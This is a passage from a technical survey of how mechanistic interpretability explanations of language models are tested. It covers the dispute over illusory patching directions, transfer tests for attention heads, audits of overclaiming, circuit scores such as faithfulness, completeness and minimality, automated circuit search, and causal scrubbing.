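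Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task. For example, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, but stops before naming the recipient. The model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had concluded that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The team searched for the signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They ran the search in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, which the earlier work had found unimportant. Their main score is the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that a patch removes. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

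| What they patched | Lead removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removes almost half the lead, but patching the whole layer slightly increases it. Someone who saw only the 46.7% might well conclude that the layer carries the signal. The layer's 3,072 hidden units write into a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from everything later, like h₁ in the toy network. DAS can combine variation in those dimensions with a direction that is normally inactive. In the residual stream, by contrast, most of the effect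 survives without the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider the direction found there genuine. They also suggest why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact. An edit like ROME's can exploit an inactive direction in an MLP layer whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard directions of this kind as facts about how networks represent information. They mainly criticize the test of discarding a direction's disconnected part. Applied to h₃, the good direction in the toy network, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

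But this calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5, and what remains of the suspect direction also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the suspect one in the toy network. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer lets the suspect direction take over the role of h₃. They argue that such a rotation would have to mix separate components in a real transformer.

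The two groups also disagree about the score. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 4% of predictions in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original figures. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half its lead without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended their score by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

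Two groups of specialists obtained nearly the same numbers but disagreed about whether those results showed a misleading mechanism or no mechanism. Whichever group is right, their disagreement is a reason not to rely on expert judgement alone. It is also a reason to expect less of general criteria, because the groups were already using explicit scores and disagreed partly about which score to trust.

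### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

A wrong explanation should be less likely to pass several tests than one. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined three tests that researchers often combine to assign a role to an attention head: whether ablating the head damages the behaviour, whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation, and whether restoring that activation in the same prompt repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test. If the activation carries the instruction to add, then copying it into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards the sum. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

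One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a strong candidate on clock-time problems. Zeroing the set of five heads that it leads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the head's own activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. When Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts used the same operation, so the patch had moved the general context of the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

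In the representative cases Quirke reports, eight heads or sets of heads passed all three standard tests, and none passed the fourth, the transfer test. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 problems per task. A failed transfer also does not prove that a head carries no instruction, because the method might miss one. To check the method, Quirke injected a known task representation into prompts that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same representation had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat passing the three standard tests as evidence of a reusable operation.

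In all three studies, a reasonable procedure gave a misleading result, and one further comparison exposed it: another dataset, a patch of the whole layer, or a control with the same operation. This does not mean experts are usually wrong, and Nanda and colleagues, for example, made several such comparisons for modular addition. But readers can weigh only the comparisons a paper reports, and they have to think of the missing ones themselves.

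### What surveys of papers have found

It is harder to say how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder of causation twice, once by its method and once by its wording. A probe, a classifier that reads information from activations, is on the first rung, and an ablation is on the second. "Correlates with" counts as first-rung wording, "mediates" as second, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. In 23 of those, the wording was two rungs higher, as when a paper uses a probe and reports what the model "encodes".

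The figure of one half is approximate. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the initial coding with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then classified the claims independently. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The strict coding rules also counted "may encode" as "encodes" and "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. If we treat the 12 claims whose gap depends only on such conventional phrases as having no gap, the share falls to 47%.

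Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that their figure is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of their examples of overstatement is a claim of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, from a paper whose findings several groups have independently replicated.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before an experiment can support a particular causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can. A large patching effect is no evidence that the assumption holds, since the effect may come from that pathway.

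In a sample of ten papers, Lin and Liu found no section dedicated to these assumptions. Six papers discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, where they should have stated their assumptions. A single coder assessed the papers, which were deliberately selected to cover four kinds of method, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would not normally reveal a section in the main text. They agreed in only 57% of cases on how much a paper disclosed. The ten-paper result is therefore more informative, despite the smaller sample.

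The two surveys are more relevant to how much work it takes to judge an explanation, since neither tested whether any explanation was false. If readers cannot tell from a claim's wording or from a list of assumptions what kind of evidence supports the claim, each of them has to work it out from the experiments.

### Making bespoke evidence easier to audit

One response is to keep tests that fit each claim and make them easier to check. Lin and Liu borrow a convention from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions under which their estimates count as causal effects. They would require a paper to do five things:

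1. Say in the abstract whether it claims causation or only association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim there.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

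For the indirect-object circuit, the list would contain three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about inactive pathways from the start. Lin and Liu warn that researchers may fill the section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

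Lan and colleagues, who include Quirke, propose to go beyond the individual paper. They want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time, because such material now gets lost in forum threads and chat servers. Guidelines would grow out of public debate on the platform. A separate system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and would flag the claim if one of them turned out to be wrong. Software agents could trace these dependencies, with people checking the output. Lan and colleagues give some early examples of checklist items:

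| Applies to | Known mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | The explanation fails on other data | Test it on held-out distributions and counterfactual inputs |
| Any method | The paper shows only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report failures |
| Any method | The method finds structure where there is none | Run it on random models or scrambled labels |
| Probing | Readers take a correlation for a cause | Follow up with interventions |
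| Activation patching | The result depends on the corrupted prompt | Use several prompt distributions and report the variation |

The first check would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221. But varying the prompts would probably not have revealed the inactive pathway in GPT-2 Small, because the direction had its effect across many prompts. A checklist is most useful against mistakes that people have already made and described. Lan and colleagues do not want anyone to treat a completed checklist as proof of quality. Their platform also depends on active users, whom they have not yet recruited.

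These measures would save readers the work of reconstructing a paper's assumptions, but someone would still have to decide whether each assumption is plausible for the network in question. A disclosure section also provides no score for comparing two explanations or for checking whether a revised hypothesis is better than the previous one. The proposals therefore reduce the work that Chan and colleagues describe but do not provide the automatic check they want.

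There is also a case against introducing standards too early. Lan and colleagues grant that a new field gains from free-form work while nobody yet knows what good practice is, but they think researchers now have enough experience to begin setting rules, provided the rules are minimal and open to revision. The field's history gives the objection some support. Olsson and colleagues smeared keys and Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies because they had new ideas about particular networks, which no checklist would have provided. Anyone setting a standard for patching in 2023 would have had to choose between the two scores that Makelov and Wu were about to dispute. But these are mainly reasons to let researchers find explanations and invent tests freely. They are weaker reasons to reject a common check for finished explanations, since researchers can use one alongside tests designed for a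 single claim.

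## Scoring a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A standard check is easiest to design for circuits, because a circuit is a list of components and connections. Researchers can disable everything not on the list and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed this idea into three criteria and applied them to their own explanation of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects.

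### The indirect-object circuit

The task is the one from the dispute over patching single directions. A text mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the behaviour as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

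GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The circuit contains 26 of them, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to signal, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal the repeat directly |
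| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled |

The last class was unexpected. When the team disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function.

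Wang and colleagues disabled heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same templates but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar the same while leaving no name as the obvious answer. They never ablated the MLPs, so every score below describes the chosen heads working together with all 12 MLP layers. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are disabled.

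### Three criteria

Let F(M) be the average lead of the full model M, and F(C) the average lead when only the circuit C is running. *Faithfulness* requires the two to be close:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. But the whole network, offered as the circuit, would meet this criterion trivially, because the gap would be zero.

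Redundancy causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a model contains two interchangeable parts, A and B, and has a lead of 4 as long as either is working. A circuit consisting of A alone also has a lead of 4, so it is perfectly faithful, although it omits half the mechanism. *Completeness* exposes the omission by disabling the same components in the circuit and in the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in C.

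If K is the whole of A, the circuit has nothing left and its lead is 0, while the model still has B and a lead of 4. The gap of 4 means the circuit is missing something.

*Minimality* closes the loophole. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components in the circuit for which removing v makes a difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large.

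The set K is needed because parts of a circuit can be redundant. In a circuit containing both A and B, removing a piece of A changes nothing while B is working. If we disable B first, removing the same piece reduces the lead from 4 to 0. Removing an irrelevant component makes no difference whatever K is, so the whole network, which contains such components, fails this test, although it passes the other two.

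The backup heads show that judging circuits by faithfulness alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads. Its gap from the full model was about 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's gap. But when they disabled randomly chosen sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, they found that the naive circuit was incomplete. The 26-head circuit did well on these tests.

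The circuit did not pass the hardest test. Completeness must hold for *every* set K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. The team therefore also ran a search that built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole lead of 3.56, and equally large ones for the naive circuit. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them. The circuit did better on minimality, but the standard was lenient. Every component changed the lead by at least 1% of the model's 3.56, which is less than 0.04 logits.

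Later work, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), often uses a simpler completeness test that disables the entire circuit, as in the earlier "eat" example. This is the original test with K equal to the whole of C, so it leaves out the partial sets on which the indirect-object circuit did poorly. *Sparse Transformer* extends the analysis of "eat" to 16 prompts with circuits of 20 neurons each. Fourteen circuits reproduced at least 95% of the target word's probability, but disabling the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts. At least three of the faithful circuits therefore had substantial backup elsewhere in the model, which the faithfulness scores alone would not have shown.

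Minimality can conflict with the other two criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies all three criteria to a newer explanation. A circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. The final set of 189 heads does better than the intact model but, by the paper's own account, is no longer a sparse circuit.

The three criteria test only which components belong to the circuit, so swapping the descriptions of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers would leave every score the same. Wang and colleagues had to support the roles with separate evidence, such as attention patterns and a prediction about errors. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared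 with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

### Turning leads into a percentage

The figure of 87% is the *logit difference recovered*, the circuit's lead divided by the model's. An invented example with three prompts shows how it works:

| Prompt | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
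| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average lead | 3.17 | 2.83 | 89% |

The circuit's lead differs from the model's by exactly one logit on every prompt. If we average the leads first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 89% of the model's lead, but averaging the three percentages gives 152%. The third prompt dominates the second calculation because the model's lead there is so small.

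This happens with real circuits too. Miller and colleagues recalculated the indirect-object score prompt by prompt and got substantially higher percentages. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they want researchers to report the worst case as well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) prefers to average first, arguing that extreme values on prompts with a small lead are an artefact of division and don't indicate a serious defect in the circuit. That is a good reason to distrust the outliers, but averaging first also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they partly do in the example, so a circuit can have a high average score and still often be wrong.

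A score also needs a sensible zero. Suppose a model chooses among three answers and is right 93% of the time, and the circuit is right 63% of the time. Dividing gives 68%, but a network with everything disabled would still guess right about 33% of the time. Many papers therefore subtract the score of the fully ablated network:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated).

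Faithfulness here is (63 − 33) / (93 − 33), or 0.5. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit disabled, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Subtracting a baseline does not keep the score between 0 and 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found on one variant of a task against data from other variants, and 125 of its 817 scores fell outside that range, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49. One cause is again a small denominator, which occurs when the full model does little better than the ablated one. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds the score too unstable for general question sets and replaces it with another measure. A value above 1 can also mean that the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. For example, a circuit without the negative name movers may have a larger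 lead than the full model.

### One circuit, many scores

The percentage depends even more on how the experimenter disables the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues describe a test procedure by six choices:

| Choice | Some options | Original test of the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Components, single connections, whole paths | Components |
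| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, noise | Mean |
| Positions in the text | All, or only specified ones | Specified |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The options they list allow 384 combinations, although some would make little sense. They compared seven well-known circuit papers and found that no two used the same combination.

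Some of these differences change what the test measures. For example, a researcher can ablate everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt, or restore the circuit's activations on a corrupted prompt. Both test whether the circuit is sufficient. But in the second test, each restored head sends its clean signal to all later components, so components outside the circuit can help produce the answer. In the first test, if the researcher ablates single connections, clean information can travel only along the connections in the circuit.

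Miller and colleagues then changed one choice at a time for the indirect-object circuit:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |

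Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by connections and positions, so the test closest to their claim ablates connections at specified positions. The median score on that test was well above 100%, but other combinations gave scores below 0%. If they had started with one of those combinations, they might have trusted the circuit less or added different connections to it.

Two other circuits behaved similarly. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, fills in parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better with mean values than with resampled ones. It scored poorly when they kept it only at its specified positions, which suggests that important computation also happens at other positions. The sports circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter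 model Pythia, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. It scored far better with mean ablation than with resampling, where it got 0% right. The resampled activations came from an athlete in a different sport, so they not only removed information but also pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport rather than to find a full circuit.

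Miller and colleagues think that some of these choices follow from the claim. A circuit specified by connections should be tested on connections, and one specified by positions should be tested on positions. The choice of replacement value doesn't follow in this way, because "the ablation partly determines the task." They show this with a tiny transformer that they understand completely because its weights were compiled from a program. It reads a string of letters and outputs, at each point, the proportion of letters so far that were "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with the position from another string, which is the same, so the circuit can do without the connection. Both circuits are correct, but for slightly different tasks, one of which includes working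 out the position.

The same applies to indirect objects. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that signal that a name should come next. It can leave them out under mean ablation over similar sentences, because the averages still carry that information. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only when reported with what the test leaves in place.

### Searching for a high score

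These choices matter more once software uses the score to find circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the long series of patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, measures faithfulness by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It works as follows:

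1. Start with every connection in the network, and move from the output back towards the input.
2. At each component, replace the signal on one incoming connection with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, put it back.

A higher threshold gives a smaller and less faithful circuit. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts, and that the method fails in some settings. Some of the apparent failures came from comparing results with the wrong circuit. On the compiled letter-counting model, three search methods that used resampling seemed to miss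 part of the correct circuit, but Miller and colleagues pointed out that this circuit was correct for zero ablation. All three results were perfect when compared with the correct circuit for resampling.

A search of this kind can produce a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. In the example with two interchangeable parts, ACDC could remove A without making the circuit less faithful, but it would then have to keep B. Which part it kept would depend on the order of the search.

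Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar arbitrariness in practice. They ran ACDC repeatedly on five language models that had to copy a repeated sequence, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The 75 resulting circuits differed in their connections, but circuits found on one kind of word generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, so different connections need not mean that a model handles common and rare words differently. They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing whole heads had lowered the score for the indirect-object circuit, so no simple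 correction would make tests of whole components comparable with tests of selected connections.

The more directly a method optimises the score, the more likely it is to exploit the score's weaknesses. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to find circuits by rewarding them for faithfulness, and warns that a high score may be an artefact of the reward. It therefore adds three checks: whether the circuit includes the components people had already found, whether disabling it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse.

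### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Optimising a score is reasonable if the score at least ranks circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network. They measured each circuit in two ways:

- F, its faithfulness, is the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts.
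- Q, its held-out behaviour, is the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, mistakes included. (For the task with years, Q is the share of valid answers.)

A pair is *misranked* if one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

In the first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for indirect objects, years, docstrings and acronyms, and replaced some of their components with components from outside the circuit. F, computed by resampling, misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. They also found misranking in all ten of the artificial models with known circuits that they tested.

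They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task. ACDC was one. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once, by multiplying the change in its signal by the gradient of the output measure. EAP-IG averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and Edge-SP uses training to learn which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language tasks, for each way of computing F:

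| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Other measures did not solve the problem. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probability 17.6%.

How serious this is depends on Q, which itself depends on the choice of ablation method. Geng and colleagues had to disable the rest of the network to find out what answer a circuit gives, and they always did so by resampling. In the columns for mean and zero ablation, a "misranked" pair is therefore one on which two ablation methods disagree. Someone who considers mean ablation the better test could say that resampling got the ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues support their choice by noting that the published indirect-object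 circuit reaches 99% on Q and that the known circuits in the artificial models reach at least 97%. But the published docstring circuit reaches only 34%. Given Miller's results, that low score may be due as much to resampling connections as to the circuit itself.

The resampling column is more informative because F and Q use the same kind of replacement there, although they still measure different things. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but gets the answer wrong. One that gives 99% and 1% gets it right with a divergence of 1.57. F ranks the first circuit higher and Q the second, and it is not obvious that Q is right. The differences were also small. Among misranked pairs in this column, the circuit that F ranked higher was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the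 search method. With 100 prompts and three resampled runs for each, one point corresponds to three answers out of 300. However, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits under resampling involved a loss of at least five points. The results show that faithfulness is unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality, but they are weaker evidence that it often ranks a much worse circuit higher.

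Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion". Replacing signals outside the circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and Q differed by at least half a point. Without changing either circuit, they restored the intact model's signals on some excluded connections. In 96 cases, they found a set of restored connections that made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first, on both the search prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

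This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. They are less clearly the main cause of misranking, because the search tried up to 50 sets for each pair and needed only one to work. All 100 pairs started out misranked, so the figure of 96 does not show how often the same search would overturn a *correct* ranking. Geng and colleagues add that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

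### Reporting several scores

If each score depends on choices that nobody can fully justify, researchers can at least report more than one. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions of evaluation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the idea into software called CircuitKIT, which computes six diagnostics for any circuit:

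1. Patching: how much of the behaviour survives when signals outside the circuit take their values from a corrupted prompt.
2. Ablation: how much survives when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit.
3. Stability: how similar the circuits are when the search runs on different samples of data.
4. Robustness: whether the patching score holds when the prompts change, for example through paraphrase.
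5. Baselines: whether the circuit beats others of the same size, including random ones.
6. Generalisation: whether it also works on a related task.

Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit:

| Search method | Patching | Ablation (zero) | Published heads found |
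|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

The first three circuits have indistinguishable scores under patching but very different scores under ablation. CD-T does well on both tests but finds none of the published heads. It may still have found the same mechanism, because 12 of its top 15 components are MLPs, which Wang and colleagues never ablated and so could not have included. ACDC's scores are low partly because the comparison forced its set of connections into a fixed number of components.

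The two scores can differ in sign. In a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, a circuit for refusing harmful requests scored 0.85 on patching and −2.61 on ablation. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, it favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favours complying with harmless ones. The patching score alone would have been badly misleading about how the circuit behaves in isolation.

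Reporting both numbers shows the disagreement, but which one to believe still depends on whether the claim is about the circuit within a working network or on its own. The six diagnostics also leave out two of the original three criteria. Patching and ablation both test whether the circuit is enough. None of the six disables the circuit to see what the rest of the network can do without it, and none checks whether each component is necessary. The missing check for necessity matters here because, at the setting used in these experiments, the search discards only 30% of the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the "circuit" for indirect objects keeps 371 of 528 components and has a perfect patching score.

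## Causal scrubbing: one test derived from any precise explanation

Unlike circuit scores, causal scrubbing tests the roles that an explanation gives to its components as well as the choice of components. Redwood Research published the method in December 2022 as a single procedure for testing any explanation that a researcher can state precisely. A program works out which activations should be replaceable without harming the behaviour if the explanation is correct. It then replaces them all at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains. An ordinary resampling ablation is the special case in which the explanation claims only that one component is irrelevant.

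### What the researcher has to supply

The input to the test has three parts:

- A graph of the network. Its nodes are computations, and its output must equal the network's output on every input in the dataset.
- A graph of the explanation. Its nodes are features that a person can state, such as "the first number is above 3".
- A mapping from each node of the explanation to a different node of the network. Wherever the explanation has an arrow between two nodes, the network must have an arrow between the corresponding two.

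Researchers can redraw the network's graph as they like, provided the output stays the same. They might group dozens of heads into one node, or split a component into an estimate and a remainder:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)).

Here f is the researcher's own formula for what the MLP computes, and the researcher can claim that only f(x) matters. If f is a poor guess, the remainder contains information that the behaviour depends on, and the score will fall.

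The mapping doesn't specify how a feature translates into an activation. The test therefore checks the weaker claim that if two inputs give a feature the same value, the corresponding activations are interchangeable. Any part of the network that the mapping leaves out counts as irrelevant.

### A run by hand

Redwood's introductory example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs True or False. Nodes A, B and C each compute something from the numbers, and node D combines their outputs into an answer. According to the explanation, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs True if either check succeeds. The explanation also treats node C and the third number as irrelevant. The behaviour to explain is the network's loss, which compares D's output with the correct answer.

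The explanation permits two kinds of swap. The first replaces an activation with its value on an equivalent input. If the network is running on (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. We can also replace D's activation, because D should output True on both inputs. But we can't replace B's, because the second number is above 3 only in (5, 6, 7). The second kind replaces anything irrelevant with its value on any input. This applies to C, to the second and third numbers where they enter A, and to the first and third where they enter B.

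The algorithm combines these swaps by working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the current node. For each one that appears in the explanation, draw a new input that gives the feature there the same value as the reference input does. Then go to that node and repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new input as the reference.
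3. For the irrelevant nodes that feed the current node, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
4. When the search reaches the numbers themselves, take them from the latest reference input, and compute everything forwards to the output.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input and True as the correct answer, one run might make these draws:

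| Part of the network | Condition on the draw | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | First number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | Second number not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (7, 3, 6) |
| C | None | (1, 2, 5) |
| Second and third numbers entering A | None | (0, 7, 2) |
| First and third numbers entering B | None | (9, 5, 8) |

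A now runs on (4, 7, 2), B on (9, 3, 8) and C on (1, 2, 5). The reference input supplies only the correct answer. If the explanation is right, A's check succeeds and B's fails, so D still outputs True.

Suppose instead that A really checks whether the first number is above 5. The intact network still gets (5, 6, 7) right because B's check succeeds. In the scrubbed run, A's check fails on 4 and B's fails on 3, so D outputs False and the loss rises.

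### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Redwood chose resampling because researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to the task. They rarely make the stronger claim that nothing uses the output. Replacing the output with enormous numbers would test that claim, and would break almost any network. Later components may still rely on an irrelevant output having roughly its usual size and spread. An activation from a random input has those properties but no connection with the current input.

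On this view, zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network, one without the component. Redwood objects that these ablations push the network into unfamiliar states, remove variation, and have an unpredictable effect on measured performance. For example, suppose a model that estimates house prices happens to guess higher whenever one irrelevant component is fixed at its average. Mean ablation would make the component look important on houses the model already overprices, but would seem to improve the model on houses it underprices.

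Removing variation can also hide a component's role. If training randomly switched components off, the network may have learned to use a backup whenever one of them outputs zero. Zero ablation then triggers the backup and makes the original component look useless. Replacing the component's output with its value on another input would not trigger the backup.

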